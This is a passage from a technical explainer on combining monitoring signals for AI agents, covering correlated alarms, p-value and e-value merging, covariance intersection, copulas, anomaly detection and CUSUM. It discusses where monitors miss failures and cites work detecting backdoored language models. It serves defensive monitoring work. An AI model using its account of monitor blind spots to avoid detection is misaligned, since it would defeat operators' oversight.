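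An operator who ignores the correlation also gets the threshold wrong. A signal's *z-score* is how many standard deviations it is above its average in healthy runs. The sum of five independent z-scores has a variance of 5, so for bell-shaped scores a threshold of $2.33\sqrt{5} = 5.2$ flags 1% of healthy runs. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance is $5 + 20 \times 0.5 = 15$. The same threshold is then only $5.2/\sqrt{15} = 1.34$ standard deviations above the mean and flags about 9% of healthy runs. The service would have about 9,000 false alarms a day instead of the 1,000 its operator expected.

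The error grows as the target false-alarm rate gets lower. A threshold set under independence for a rate of 0.018%, at which half of one signal's alarms would be genuine, would flag about 2% of healthy runs, more than a hundred times the target. The operator can correct the threshold by computing the total on a large set of healthy runs and using the observed distribution, but the shared errors would still reduce detection power.

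### Separate dependence in healthy and failing runs

Dependence between signals in healthy runs determines how often they raise false alarms together, while dependence in failing runs determines how often they miss the same failure. The two have different causes. For example, invoices that are hard to process can produce shared false alarms, while a type of failure that leaves no trace in any signal produces shared misses.

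If two signals each catch 90% of failures and their misses are independent, both fire on 81% of failing runs and at least one fires on 99%. Depending on how much their misses overlap, the first figure can range from 80% to 90% and the second from 90% to 100%. If both signals miss the same failures, accepting either alarm catches only 90%, the same as one signal alone, and the operator still has to read the extra false alarms.

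Engineers cannot detect either kind of dependence from separate test reports for two signals. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, stresses that they have to measure it from paired data, with both sensors' errors recorded at the same moment. Even paired data can mislead someone who checks one pair of signals at a time. In one of Graf's examples, two sources each supply two signals, and every correlation across the sources is 0.4, but the sum of one source's signals has a correlation of 0.8 with the sum of the other's. Two groups of telemetry can therefore be much more strongly correlated than any single entry in a correlation table suggests.

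Dependence between signals is usually harder to estimate among failing runs than among other runs. If the signals miss failures independently, about 1% of the day's 20 failing runs escape both, or one every five days. Observing ten of these would take about fifty days, and someone would have to find and label every failure. People are also least likely to find the failures that escape both signals, since neither raised an alarm.

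A small test set gives little evidence about whether two signals miss the same failures. Suppose that, in the worst case, both miss exactly the same tenth of failures. A random sample of 20 failing runs would have a 12% chance of containing no joint miss, which would make the signals look perfectly complementary.

Dubey's judge model and behavioural monitor missed different kinds of failure, so the dependence between their misses can change when the mix of failures changes, even if both detectors stay the same. Researchers have also measured shared errors directly in panels of language-model monitors.

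### When dependence helps

Two signals that are uninformative on their own can reveal an agent's state when compared. Suppose the tool log contains a request for human approval in half of healthy runs and half of failing runs, and the agent's final report mentions such a request at the same rates. Each signal then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a Chair–Varshney weight of zero, so adding up their separate evidence can't distinguish healthy runs from failing ones. But suppose also that the log and the report always agree in healthy runs and always disagree in failing runs, because a failing agent either reports a request it never made or omits one it did make. Checking whether the two match then separates the groups perfectly.

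Graded scores allow a less extreme version. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the distances, in standard deviations, between the healthy and failing averages of two bell-shaped scores, and let both groups have the same correlation $\rho$. The best weighted sum separates the groups by $d$ standard deviations, where

$$d^2 = \frac{\delta_1^2 - 2\rho\,\delta_1\delta_2 + \delta_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

In the running example, the score has $\delta_1 = 3.6$. A measure of task difficulty that has the same distribution in healthy and failing runs has $\delta_2 = 0$, but if its correlation with the score is 0.8, adding it raises the separation from 3.6 to 6.0, because the best rule subtracts the part of the score that difficulty explains. At 90% detection, false alarms would fall from 1,000 a day to about one every nine days, provided the signals still follow bell curves that far into the tails.

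Under the same formula, a good signal can add nothing. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta_2 = 1.8$, the second score has an AUROC of about 0.90 by itself, but the combined separation stays at 3.6. A weaker second score, with $\delta_2$ below 1.8, does help, but only if the rule gives it a negative weight. For a given first score, a higher second score then lowers the estimated probability of failure, because it suggests that a shared error has inflated both scores. Testing signals one by one and keeping those with the best AUROC can therefore select the wrong set.

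### The search for the best rule

These calculations assume that both scores are available in one place. If each monitor sends only a yes or no, someone must also decide which readings count as a yes. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, studied a small version of this problem. Two sensors each see one of a finite number of readings and send one bit to a central processor, which raises an alarm only if both bits are 1. The designer knows all the joint probabilities and wants the rules that produce the fewest errors.

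When the sensors are independent in each group, the best rule for each is a threshold on its own likelihood ratio. A sensor with 20 possible readings then has 21 candidate rules, and a computer can try all 441 pairs. Without independence, the best rule might sort the readings into 0 and 1 in any way, so each sensor has $2^{20}$ candidate rules and there are about a trillion pairs.

Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is *NP-complete*. Nobody has found a method for solving such problems that stays manageable as they grow, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The result holds even when someone who saw both readings would never make a mistake, and even when the central processor may choose its own combining rule. The paper acknowledges that the result concerns the worst case, and typical cases may be easier. The result also doesn't apply to an operator who stores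 all the raw signals together, because that operator can compute the joint likelihood ratio directly if the distributions are known. It matters most when an operator combines ready-made alarms from separate products.

According to a footnote in the paper, assuming independence is reasonable when sensors are used to detect a known signal in independent noise, but the assumption typically fails when the signal is unknown. An agent failure that nobody has specified in advance resembles the second case, because its unknown form and strength affect all the monitors together.

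The best rules for combining two correlated signals can be strange even when both signals follow bell curves whose averages shift in a failing run. In *The good, bad, and ugly*, Willett, Swaszek and Blum (2000) worked out the best rules for reducing each signal to one bit and combining the bits in this case, which they considered arguably the simplest meaningful one. For some combinations of signal strength and correlation, one threshold per signal is optimal, just as it is for independent signals. For others, the best design ignores one signal or gives it two thresholds, so that its bit depends on whether the score falls between them. In certain cases, the best rule raises an alarm when exactly one bit is 1 but not when both are, which Willett and colleagues call bizarre. A voting scheme in which each additional 1 increases suspicion cannot implement this rule.

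### Guarantees that hold under any dependence

Operators who don't know how the signals depend on each other can instead use methods that are valid under any dependence. These methods control false alarms but miss more failures.

The simplest method is the *union bound*, also called the Bonferroni method. The share of healthy runs that trigger at least one alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate false-alarm rates. To keep the total at or below 1% with five signals, the operator sets each threshold at a 0.2% false-alarm rate. If the signals are independent, the actual total is 0.996%, which uses nearly all of the 1% allowance. If all five are copies of one signal, the actual total is only 0.2%, and the operator has tightened the threshold for no benefit. With the running example's bell curves, the five copies would catch 77% of failures, compared with 90% for a single copy set at 1%.

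If two signals each have a 1% false-alarm rate, a rule that requires both alarms to fire can have a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0% to 1%, so it guarantees no improvement over either signal alone. With three such signals, a rule that requires any two alarms to fire has a worst-case false-alarm rate of 1.5%, or 1,500 healthy runs falsely flagged a day, compared with about 30 if the signals were independent.

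#### Merging p-values

A signal's *p-value* for a run is the share of healthy runs that score at least as high, so at most 1% of healthy runs have a p-value of 1% or less. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, studied ways to merge several p-values into one without assuming anything about their dependence. The Bonferroni method merges them by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of signals.

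Taking a plain average of two signals' p-values can produce twice as many false alarms as intended. Suppose that whenever one signal's p-value is below 2%, the other's is 2% minus that value, and that the two are equal otherwise. Each p-value is valid on its own, but the average is exactly 1% in 2% of healthy runs, so an alarm set to trigger at 1% or below has a false alarm rate of 2%.

Doubling the average fixes this. To see why, let $q$ be the share of healthy runs in which the average is at most $\epsilon$. A valid p-value averages at least $q/2$ over any share $q$ of healthy runs, because even the smallest possible values would be spread evenly from 0 to $q$. The same holds for the average of several p-values, so $q/2 \le \epsilon$ and $q \le 2\epsilon$. Vovk and Wang trace the result to Rüschendorf and, independently, Meng, and note that no smaller factor works in general. They also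 show that multiplying the geometric mean by $e \approx 2.72$ gives a valid p-value.

The *Cauchy combination test* takes a different approach. It converts each p-value to $\tan[(0.5-p)\pi]$, averages the results and converts the average back. The methods can disagree sharply about the same five signals:

| Five p-values | Bonferroni | Doubled mean | $e$ × geometric mean | Cauchy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
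| One of 0.0001, four of 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| Five of 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

With the false-alarm rate limited to 1%, Bonferroni raises an alarm only in the first case and the doubled mean only in the second. The doubled mean will therefore almost always miss a failure that shows strongly in only one signal. The operator has to choose a method before seeing the data, because picking whichever gives the smallest combined p-value invalidates the guarantee on the false-alarm rate.

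In simulations, Vovk and Wang found that the Bonferroni method performed very well for independent or moderately dependent tests, while the arithmetic mean did well for heavily overlapping ones. The geometric mean did reasonably well in most of the settings they tried. Choosing a method therefore still requires a rough idea of how much the signals overlap.

The Cauchy test raises an alarm in both cases in the table, but its guarantee is weaker. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023) proves that the test becomes valid as the permitted false-alarm rate approaches zero, provided that extreme values in any two signals become effectively independent. Bell-shaped scores meet this condition unless they are perfectly correlated. *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (2025) explains that when the condition holds, the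 test also becomes equivalent to Bonferroni, so it offers no real gain in detection. The test improves on Bonferroni when extreme values do occur together, but the 2023 paper's evidence for validity in that case comes from simulations.

#### Averaging e-values

*E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) describes an alternative that makes merging much simpler. An *e-value* is a non-negative number whose average over healthy runs is at most 1. Likelihood ratios are e-values. In the running example, an alarm has a ratio of 90 and silence a ratio of about 0.101, so the average over healthy runs is 0.01 × 90 + 0.99 × 0.101 ≈ 1. Because of this limit on the average, at most 1% of healthy runs can have an e-value of 100 or higher. More generally, an operator who raises an alarm when the e-value reaches $1/\alpha$ has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$.

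The average of several e-values is always an e-value, however the signals depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum depends only on the expected values of its parts. Multiplying e-values is much more powerful, but it requires the signals to be independent, or to arrive in sequence with each e-value valid given the earlier ones. When the two alarms share half their false alarms, the product of their e-values averages about 41 over healthy runs instead of 1. With an alarm threshold of 8,100, the false-alarm rate would be 0.5%, not the 0.012% or less that a valid e-value would guarantee.

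With averaging, two alarms with e-values of 90 combine to (90 + 90)/2 = 90, the same as one alarm alone. Vovk and Wang prove that whenever a rule that treats all signals alike and stays valid under any dependence gives an e-value above 1, the average is at least as high. Under such a rule, two monitors that agree therefore count as no more evidence than one, unless the operator knows something about how they depend on each other.

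Using e-values also reduces detection power in other ways. An alarm with an e-value of 90 falls short of the threshold of 100 for a 1% false-alarm rate, even if that signal actually raises false alarms exactly 1% of the time. Converting p-values to e-values loses power too. One valid conversion, $0.5/\sqrt{p}$, turns a p-value of 1% into an e-value of only 5, and reaching 100 takes a p-value of 0.0025%.

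### Covariance intersection

Some composites estimate a quantity with a stated margin of error rather than raise an alarm, and dependence between signals can make that margin too small. Robotics engineers meet this problem when two vehicles exchange position estimates that may already contain some of the same measurements. If the engineers treat the estimates as independent, they count the shared information twice, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that the result is overconfident.

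*Covariance intersection* is the standard conservative method. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) credits Uhlmann and Julier with this bound, the first for fusing estimates whose correlation is unknown. Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the covariance matrices of the errors in two estimates $\hat x_A$ and $\hat x_B$. The method combines them as

$$P^{-1} = \omega P_A^{-1} + (1-\omega)P_B^{-1}, \qquad \hat x = P\left[\omega P_A^{-1}\hat x_A + (1-\omega)P_B^{-1}\hat x_B\right]$$

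where the engineer chooses $\omega$ between 0 and 1 to make $P$ as small as possible. Fusion under independence would add the two inverse matrices in full. Here the weights sum to 1, so shared information never counts twice.

Covariance intersection is named after the overlap of two ellipses. Each estimate's covariance matrix corresponds to an ellipse of likely errors. For any known correlation, the ellipse of the best fused estimate lies inside the overlap of the two original ellipses, as *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains. Covariance intersection produces an ellipse that contains the whole overlap, so it is large enough for every possible correlation. This holds only if neither original estimate understates its own error.

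In Graf's worked example, two estimates of a single number both have a variance of 1. Fusing them as if they were independent gives a calculated variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection keeps it at 1. When two estimates of a single number have unequal variances, the best $\omega$ puts all the weight on the more accurate one. So for an operator who wants one health score and knows nothing about the correlation, this method does no better than using the more accurate signal alone.

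Covariance intersection is more useful when the state has several dimensions. Suppose one monitor estimates an agent's progress with variance 1 and its risk with variance 4, a second monitor has these variances reversed, and each monitor's progress and risk errors are uncorrelated with each other. Covariance intersection gives an upper bound of 1.6 on the variance of each combined estimate, compared with a variance of 0.8 if the two monitors' errors were independent. The same bound holds for differences and other weighted combinations of progress and risk, provided the squared weights sum to 1. An operator who only needs progress and risk separately can get a variance of 1 for each by using the monitor that measures it better.

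In *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved that covariance intersection gives the best possible bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. For three or more estimates, a better bound may exist.

### Copula models

The alternative to guarding against every possible dependence is to model it. A *copula* is a function that describes how signals move together, separately from how each behaves alone. With copula densities $c_F$ for failing runs and $c_H$ for healthy ones, the joint likelihood ratio becomes

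$$L(x) = \frac{c_F(x)}{c_H(x)}\,\prod_i L_i(x_i)$$

The product is the rule for independent signals, and the fraction in front corrects it. When the signals are independent, both copula densities equal 1. When two signals tend to raise false alarms together, $c_H$ is large in the region where both scores are high, and the correction reduces the evidence.

Modelling the dependence between signals can recover much of the performance lost by assuming independence. He and Varshney (2015), in *Fusing Censored Dependent Data for Distributed Detection*, considered sensors that transmit only informative readings. In their simulations, rules that modelled dependence with copulas detected signals much better than a rule that assumed independence. Exact calculation required high-dimensional integrals, so they added controlled noise to the data before fusion, which reduced the computation with very little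 loss of performance.

Dependence is harder to model when there are more signals. *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018) notes that, for correlated observations with a bell-shaped distribution, the optimal rule becomes much more complicated beyond two sensors. Vine copulas deal with this by building a large dependence model from many two-signal pieces, and the engineer has to choose and fit each one.

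The choice of copula matters most in the tails, where alarms occur. If two scores follow a normal copula with a correlation of 0.5, and each score's threshold flags 1% of healthy runs, about 130 in 100,000 healthy runs will trigger both alarms, compared with 10 if the scores were independent. A t copula with the same correlation produces more joint false alarms because it links extreme values more strongly. The two copulas can look similar across nearly all healthy runs and still imply quite different precision for a joint alarm.

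According to *Distributed Bayesian Detection Under Unknown Observation Statistics* (2012), earlier studies of dependent sensors assumed that the designer knew the joint distributions. That paper instead estimates them from the messages the sensors have already sent and updates the detection rules as it goes. In its numerical examples, this worked much better than assuming independence. For a rare agent failure, though, an operator may have plenty of healthy runs to fit $c_H$ but almost no failed runs to fit $c_F$.

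## Combining signals when only healthy behaviour has been observed

A company that has just deployed an agent may have thousands of healthy runs and no known failing ones. An *anomaly detector* uses only the healthy runs. From these, the company can estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio $p_F(x)/p_H(x)$ but not the numerator, so it cannot calculate how much weight to give each signal.

The operator can still control false alarms by setting a threshold from the healthy baseline. But this works equally well for a sum, a maximum or a random number, so the operator can't use healthy runs alone to choose between combining rules.

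### Birnbaum's result

Birnbaum (1954), in *Combining Independent Tests of Significance*, showed that no single method of combining independent tests is optimal in general, and concluded that the choice should depend on the kinds of tests involved. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, describe a stronger part of his result. Any rule that would still raise its alarm if a p-value were smaller is the best possible rule for some type of failure.

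The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why. Suppose a failure makes every combination of p-values inside the rule's alarm region twice as likely as in healthy runs, and all other combinations correspondingly less likely. The likelihood ratio is then high exactly where the rule raises an alarm, so the rule is optimal against that failure. An operator who picks a rule is therefore also picking a type of failure to look for, even if they don't realise it.

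Even for a single kind of signal, the best rule for combining p-values depends on the direction of the change. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy show this for independent, exponentially distributed waiting times. If the times get longer, the best rule is Fisher's method, which adds up $\ln p_i$ and is highly sensitive to very small p-values. If they get shorter, the best rule is Pearson's method, which adds up $-\ln(1-p_i)$ and is most sensitive to the largest p-values. An agent that stalls would lengthen the gaps between tool calls, while one stuck in a fast loop would shorten them. In their simulations with a different distribution, swapping the healthy and abnormal hypotheses made the best method perform poorly and the poor one perform best.

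Theory does exclude some rules. *Karl Pearson's meta-analysis revisited* (2009) warns that Birnbaum's result does not make almost every combination reasonable, because Birnbaum also gave a stricter condition for a family of distributions that includes the bell curve. For this family, a rule is *admissible* only if the region where it raises no alarm is convex. Admissible means that no other rule is at least as good against every failure and better against some. *An adaptively weighted statistic for detecting differential gene expression* (2011) notes that alarms based on the smallest p-value meet this condition, while alarms based on the largest do not. An alarm based on the largest p-value requires every signal to be extreme, so an operator who has the graded scores can do better than requiring all of them to pass a threshold.

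In *Combining Independent One-Sided Noncentral t or Normal Mean Tests*, Marden found that for bell-shaped scores that can only rise in a failing run, the sum of z-scores and the smallest p-value are both admissible, but the sum of p-values is not. The smallest p-value belongs to the signal with the highest z-score, so the operator can't use admissibility to choose between the sum and the maximum of the z-scores.

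### The sum against the maximum

Suppose an agent produces ten independent signals, each a z-score that follows a bell curve in healthy runs. The operator allows a false-alarm rate of 1% overall and considers three rules, which add the z-scores, take the highest, or add their squares. The detection rate depends on how a failure moves the signals:

| Effect of the failure | Sum | Maximum | Sum of squares |
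|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One signal rises by 4 standard deviations | 14% | 82% | 58% |
| Three signals rise by 2 each | 33% | 36% | 40% |
| All ten signals rise by 1 | 80% | 17% | 31% |

Each rule does best in one row of the table. The sum of ten healthy z-scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10} = 3.2$, so its threshold is $2.33 \times 3.2 = 7.4$. A rise of 4 in one signal moves the sum by only 1.3 of its standard deviations, and random variation in the other nine usually hides it. When all ten rise by 1, the sum moves by 10, well past the threshold. The maximum has a higher threshold than a single signal would, 3.09, because any of the ten signals could cause a false alarm. One signal that has risen by 4 usually passes this threshold, but when all ten have risen by 1, usually none of them does.

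In the running example, with 20 failing runs a day and about 1,000 false alarms under any of these rules, the choice between sum and maximum determines whether the monitor catches about 3 failures or 16. Agents could plausibly fail in ways that affect one signal strongly or several slightly. A broken tool may affect only the error count, while an agent that has lost track of its task may write less certain text, make a few more errors and look slightly more suspicious to a judge. Dubey's monitor and FinHarness both take a maximum, which suits failures that show strongly in one signal.

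Heard and Rubin-Delanchy consider using the smallest p-value very difficult to justify in practice. They prove it optimal in a setting with an odd form of dependence, where all the other signals follow their healthy distributions, truncated to be less extreme than the worst signal. But the rule can work well without being exactly optimal. If one of ten signals rises by 4 and we don't know which, the best rule averages the ten likelihood ratios. The highest score usually accounts for most of that average, so taking the maximum comes close to the best rule in this ordinary case.

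An operator who can't choose between the sum and the maximum can run both, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. By the union bound, the combined rate is at most 1%. Together they catch at least 76% of failures that raise one signal by 4 and at least 72% of those that raise all ten by 1. These figures are at most 6 and 8 percentage points lower than using the better rule for each pattern alone at a 1% false-alarm rate. The small loss is worth accepting, but the pair covers only these two patterns. Both rules almost always miss a failure that lowers all ten signals by 1, which might happen if the agent has stopped working and keeps repeating the same confident sentence. The sum of squares, which ignores direction, still catches 31% of these failures.

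### Mahalanobis distance

The sum of squares counts correlated signals twice. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this by measuring how far a run lies from the healthy average relative to the way healthy runs usually vary:

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here $x$ holds the run's signals, $\mu$ their averages in healthy runs, and $\Sigma$ their variances and covariances in healthy runs. For two z-scores with correlation $\rho$ the formula becomes

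$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose the signals are the length of a run and its number of database queries, with a correlation of 0.8. A run that is two standard deviations above average on both has $D^2 = 4.4$. If the signals are bell-shaped, about 11% of healthy runs are at least that far out, and the agent probably had a lot of invoices. A run that is two standard deviations above average in length but two below in queries has $D^2 = 40$, which only about two healthy runs in a billion would reach. The agent might be inventing its answers instead of looking things up, or it might have received a new kind of document that needs no lookups, and $D^2$ would be the same in either case.

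Using the Mahalanobis distance also means guessing that failures will show up in directions in which healthy runs hardly vary. The distance measures each shift relative to how much healthy runs vary in that direction, so a small shift in a stable direction can score higher than a big shift in a variable one. If failing agents behave like unusually busy healthy ones, the method will tend to miss them.

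#### Too few healthy runs

The covariance matrix for ten signals has 55 separate entries, and the one for Dubey's 43 numbers has 946. The estimated matrix has no inverse unless there are more runs than signals. With only somewhat more runs, the inverse is unreliable because some combination of signals will, by chance, have varied very little in the sample. Dividing by that small variance makes ordinary new runs look extreme.

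Suppose an operator estimates the averages and covariances of ten normally distributed signals from $n$ healthy runs and sets the threshold at $D^2 = 23.2$, which would give a 1% false-alarm rate if the estimates were perfect. By a standard formula, the actual rate for new healthy runs averages 41% with $n = 20$, 8% with $n = 50$ and 1.9% with $n = 200$. With 43 signals and a threshold again chosen for a 1% rate, the actual rate averages 18% even with 200 runs.

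The runs used for the estimate would not reveal this. With 20 runs, none of them can have a $D^2$ above 18, whatever the data, because each run pulls the estimated average and covariance towards itself. An operator who checked the threshold on those runs would see no false alarms, but the monitor would then flag two in five new runs.

Min, Pham and Sun dealt with both problems in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026). Their monitor combines anomaly scores from 28 to 48 layers of a language model, using 200 clean examples. They stabilised the inverse covariance matrix with *Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage*, which mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a much simpler one and so keeps the smallest variances away from zero. They set the threshold by scoring each example with a covariance estimated from the other 199. In tests on backdoored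 models, the false-alarm rate was still 12.5–15.7% across four models, against a target of 10%, and they attribute the excess to the small sample. They also found that a general set of clean examples did not transfer to email or coding tasks, so an operator may need a separate baseline for each kind of work.

Unnoticed failures in the healthy baseline cause the opposite problem. Suppose 1 in 100 baseline runs contains a failure that raises a signal by ten standard deviations. The estimated standard deviation grows by about 40%, so a later rise of four true standard deviations is measured as only 2.8. The monitor then raises fewer false alarms than intended, and its alarm count doesn't show that it has lost sensitivity.

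### Outlier ensembles

Data-mining researchers face the same choices when they combine several anomaly detectors into an *outlier ensemble*, because the detectors' scores are often incompatible. *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores* (Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues, 2011) gives examples from one small dataset. One method compares the density of points around a case with the density around its neighbours, and ordinary cases score near 1. Another method, based on angles, produces scores from 0 to over 80,000, with low scores marking the outliers. If these scores were added together, the total would depend almost entirely on the method with the largest scale.

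#### Making scores comparable

Kriegel and colleagues first turn every score so that higher means more unusual, and then map it to the range from 0 to 1. One of their mappings fits a bell curve with mean $\mu_S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$ to all the scores $S$ from a detector:

$$\text{scaled score} = \max\left\{0,\ \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{S-\mu_S}{\sigma_S\sqrt 2}\right)\right\}$$

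A score at or below the average becomes 0, a score one standard deviation above it becomes 0.68, and a score two standard deviations above it becomes 0.95. The mapping never reverses the order of two scores, so it leaves a detector's own ranking essentially unchanged and affects only how the detector combines with others.

Kriegel and colleagues say their scaled scores can be interpreted as probabilities, but acknowledge that each score depends on its detector's assumptions and is not perfectly calibrated. When failures are rare, a high scaled score is far above the actual probability that the run is failing. In the running example, if healthy scores follow a bell curve, about 2,500 healthy runs a day get a scaled score of 0.95 or more, so fewer than 1% of the runs that score this high would be failing.

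They also point out that a detector that always outputs 0 is almost perfectly calibrated when outliers are rare, so they gave outliers and ordinary cases equal total weight when measuring error. On a set of handwritten digits, the bell-curve mapping cut the error of a nearest-neighbour detector from 31% under simple linear scaling to 12%. It raised the error of another detector, based on distances to reference points, from 54% to 58%. Without labels, an operator could not tell whether the mapping had reduced or increased the error.

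#### Averages and maxima

After scaling, the ensemble needs a rule for combining the scores, and the arguments resemble those about combining ten z-scores. In *Outlier Ensembles*, Aggarwal (2013) warns that averaging can dilute a good detector's score, sometimes drastically, because most detectors may miss a difficult outlier. The usual objection to taking the maximum instead is that with many detectors, one of them will produce a high score by chance. Aggarwal replies that this affects every case equally, so the ranking stays sound.

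His reply holds for someone who ranks a fixed batch and inspects the top few. It is less reassuring for an agent monitor with a fixed threshold, because the operator has to raise the threshold each time they add a detector to the ensemble. If the maximum is also taken over the steps of a run, longer runs have more chances to produce a high score.

#### Choosing members without labels

Removing uninformative signals can help more than changing how the signals are combined. If one signal rises by 4 standard deviations during a failure and the others carry no information, the sum catches 14% of failures with ten signals, 30% with five and 95% with the useful signal alone. However, it is hard to identify the useful signal without examples of failed runs.

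When no failures have been observed, a common approach is to treat the consensus of the signals as the truth and keep the signals that agree with it. This can remove the most useful signal. Suppose four signals mostly reflect how hard the task is and have correlations of 0.5 with each other, while a fifth is unrelated to them and is the only one that responds to failures. Across healthy runs, each of the four has a correlation of 0.75 with the average of all five, while the fifth has a correlation of only 0.30, so selecting by agreement would drop the fifth first.

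More refined versions judge each detector only on cases similar to the one in question. *LSCP* (2018) and *DCSO* (2019) do this, and both tried averages and maxima at two stages, first to build a reference that stands in for the truth and then to combine the chosen detectors. *LSCP* recommends a maximum followed by an average, because averaging first weakens the information. *DCSO* recommends an average followed by a maximum, because a reference built from maxima is too unstable. Opposite recommendations from such similar methods are roughly what one would expect from Birnbaum's result.

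### What labelled failures would add

Labelled failures show which way the signals move, so the operator doesn't have to guess the pattern. A few can be enough if they are all of the same kind. In the ten-signal example, suppose an operator averages each signal's z-score across five failing runs and uses the ten averages as weights. If the failure raises one signal by 4, the weighted sum catches about 93% of later cases, compared with 82% for the maximum. If it raises all ten by 1, the weighted sum catches about 72%, compared with 80% for the plain sum and 17% for the maximum.

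Min and colleagues made a similar comparison on one model, Llama-3-8B. Their anomaly detector missed 9.4% of the attacks, while the best classifier trained on labelled attacks missed 5.6%, even though each test used a type of attack the classifier had not been trained on. They argue that a defender who has received a tampered model would not have such labels.

Labels also allow corrections during design. *Boosting*, a standard way to improve classifiers, concentrates each new round of training on the cases that earlier rounds got wrong. Aggarwal and Sathe explain in *Bias Reduction in Outlier Ensembles* that such methods are hard to use for outliers because they need a measure of error at intermediate steps. *How to spot outliers* (2026) used labelled data to give higher weights to methods with few false alarms and to set the thresholds for a green, amber or red result. It still added an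 override that makes the result red if three scores are red, whatever the weighted average. Without the override, if ten equally weighted methods gave three scores of 1.0 and seven of 0.4, the average would be 0.58, which counts as green.

An operator needs failing runs to measure a detection rate. Engineers who have none often create them, for example by corrupting tool outputs or planting hostile instructions. Kriegel and colleagues raise a concern about artificial outliers that applies here too. Such outliers are easy to evaluate, but they can lead to methods that fit the idealised case too closely.

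In the ten-signal example, suppose engineers inject tool crashes, which raise the error signal by 4 and leave the other nine unchanged. A monitor trained on these crashes puts nearly all the weight on the error signal and detects 95% of further injected crashes. If real failures instead raise all ten signals by 1, the same monitor detects 9% of them, while the plain sum, which needs no training, would have detected 80%. Testing on more injected crashes would not reveal this problem. A better check is to inject several kinds of failure and test on each kind after training only on the others, as Min and colleagues did with their attacks, although this still covers only failures that someone has thought of.

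## Combining signals over time: state filters and running alarms

The rules described so far evaluate a finished run once. A monitor that can stop an agent has to evaluate the run at every step, and each step is another chance for a false alarm.

Suppose a signal has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, and its errors are independent from step to step. A healthy run of 200 steps then has an 18% chance ($1 - 0.999^{200}$) of at least one false alarm. With three such signals, independent of each other, the chance is 45%. In the running example, about 18,000 healthy runs a day would have a false alarm with one signal, and about 45,000 with three.

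The false-alarm rate per run also depends on the length of the run. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 20-step run has a 2% chance of at least one, and a 1,000-step run has a 63% chance. To keep the rate at 1% for 200-step runs, the operator can allow only about one false alarm per 20,000 steps. For an agent that never stops, alarms per day is a more useful measure. Some security products keep a risk score for each user or machine over many days, which also changes how many alerts analysts receive.

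In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. If each cluster lasts ten steps, the same false-alarm rate of 0.1% of steps affects only about 2% of 200-step runs. An operator therefore can't calculate the rate per run from the rate per step alone, and has to measure it on whole healthy runs.

*E-valuator* (2025) directly limits the share of successful runs that raise an alarm at any step. After each step, it tests whether the run will end in a correct answer, using the scores so far from a verifier, a model that rates the agent's work. It doesn't require these scores to be independent across steps.

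E-values are a general way to get such a limit. If each step's e-value is valid given all the earlier steps, the running product ever reaches 100 in at most 1% of healthy runs. But the product can become very small during a long healthy stretch. For a signal that rises by two standard deviations in a failure, each healthy step lowers the logarithm of the product by 2 on average, and each failing step raises it by 2. If the failure starts at step 51, the product takes about 50 more steps just to return to its starting value.

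### CUSUM

Page's *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) rule of 1954 avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. Let $\ell_t$ be the log likelihood ratio of the reading at step $t$. The total is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + \ell_t), \qquad C_0 = 0$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when $C_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. The total measures the evidence for a failure that began at whichever past step makes the evidence strongest, so the operator doesn't need to know the onset.

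For a bell-shaped z-score that rises by two standard deviations in a failure, $\ell_t = 2z_t - 2$. A threshold of 8.3 gives about 1% of healthy 200-step runs a false alarm. In this invented run, the failure starts at step 5:

| Step | z-score | $\ell_t$ | CUSUM |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
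| 6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 9.8 (alarm) |

No single reading in the table is extreme. A rule applied to one step at a time would need a threshold of 3.9 standard deviations to match CUSUM's false-alarm rate per run, and would take 34 steps on average to detect this failure, compared with about five for CUSUM. For a sudden jump of five standard deviations, though, the one-step rule is slightly faster.

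The operator has to choose the size of the rise in advance. If the real rise is only 0.8 standard deviations, each failing step lowers the total by 0.4 on average, and the total keeps returning to zero. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) addresses this problem for language-model outputs. Its CUSUM-type detectors are built from e-values and learn what the change looks like from the incoming data.

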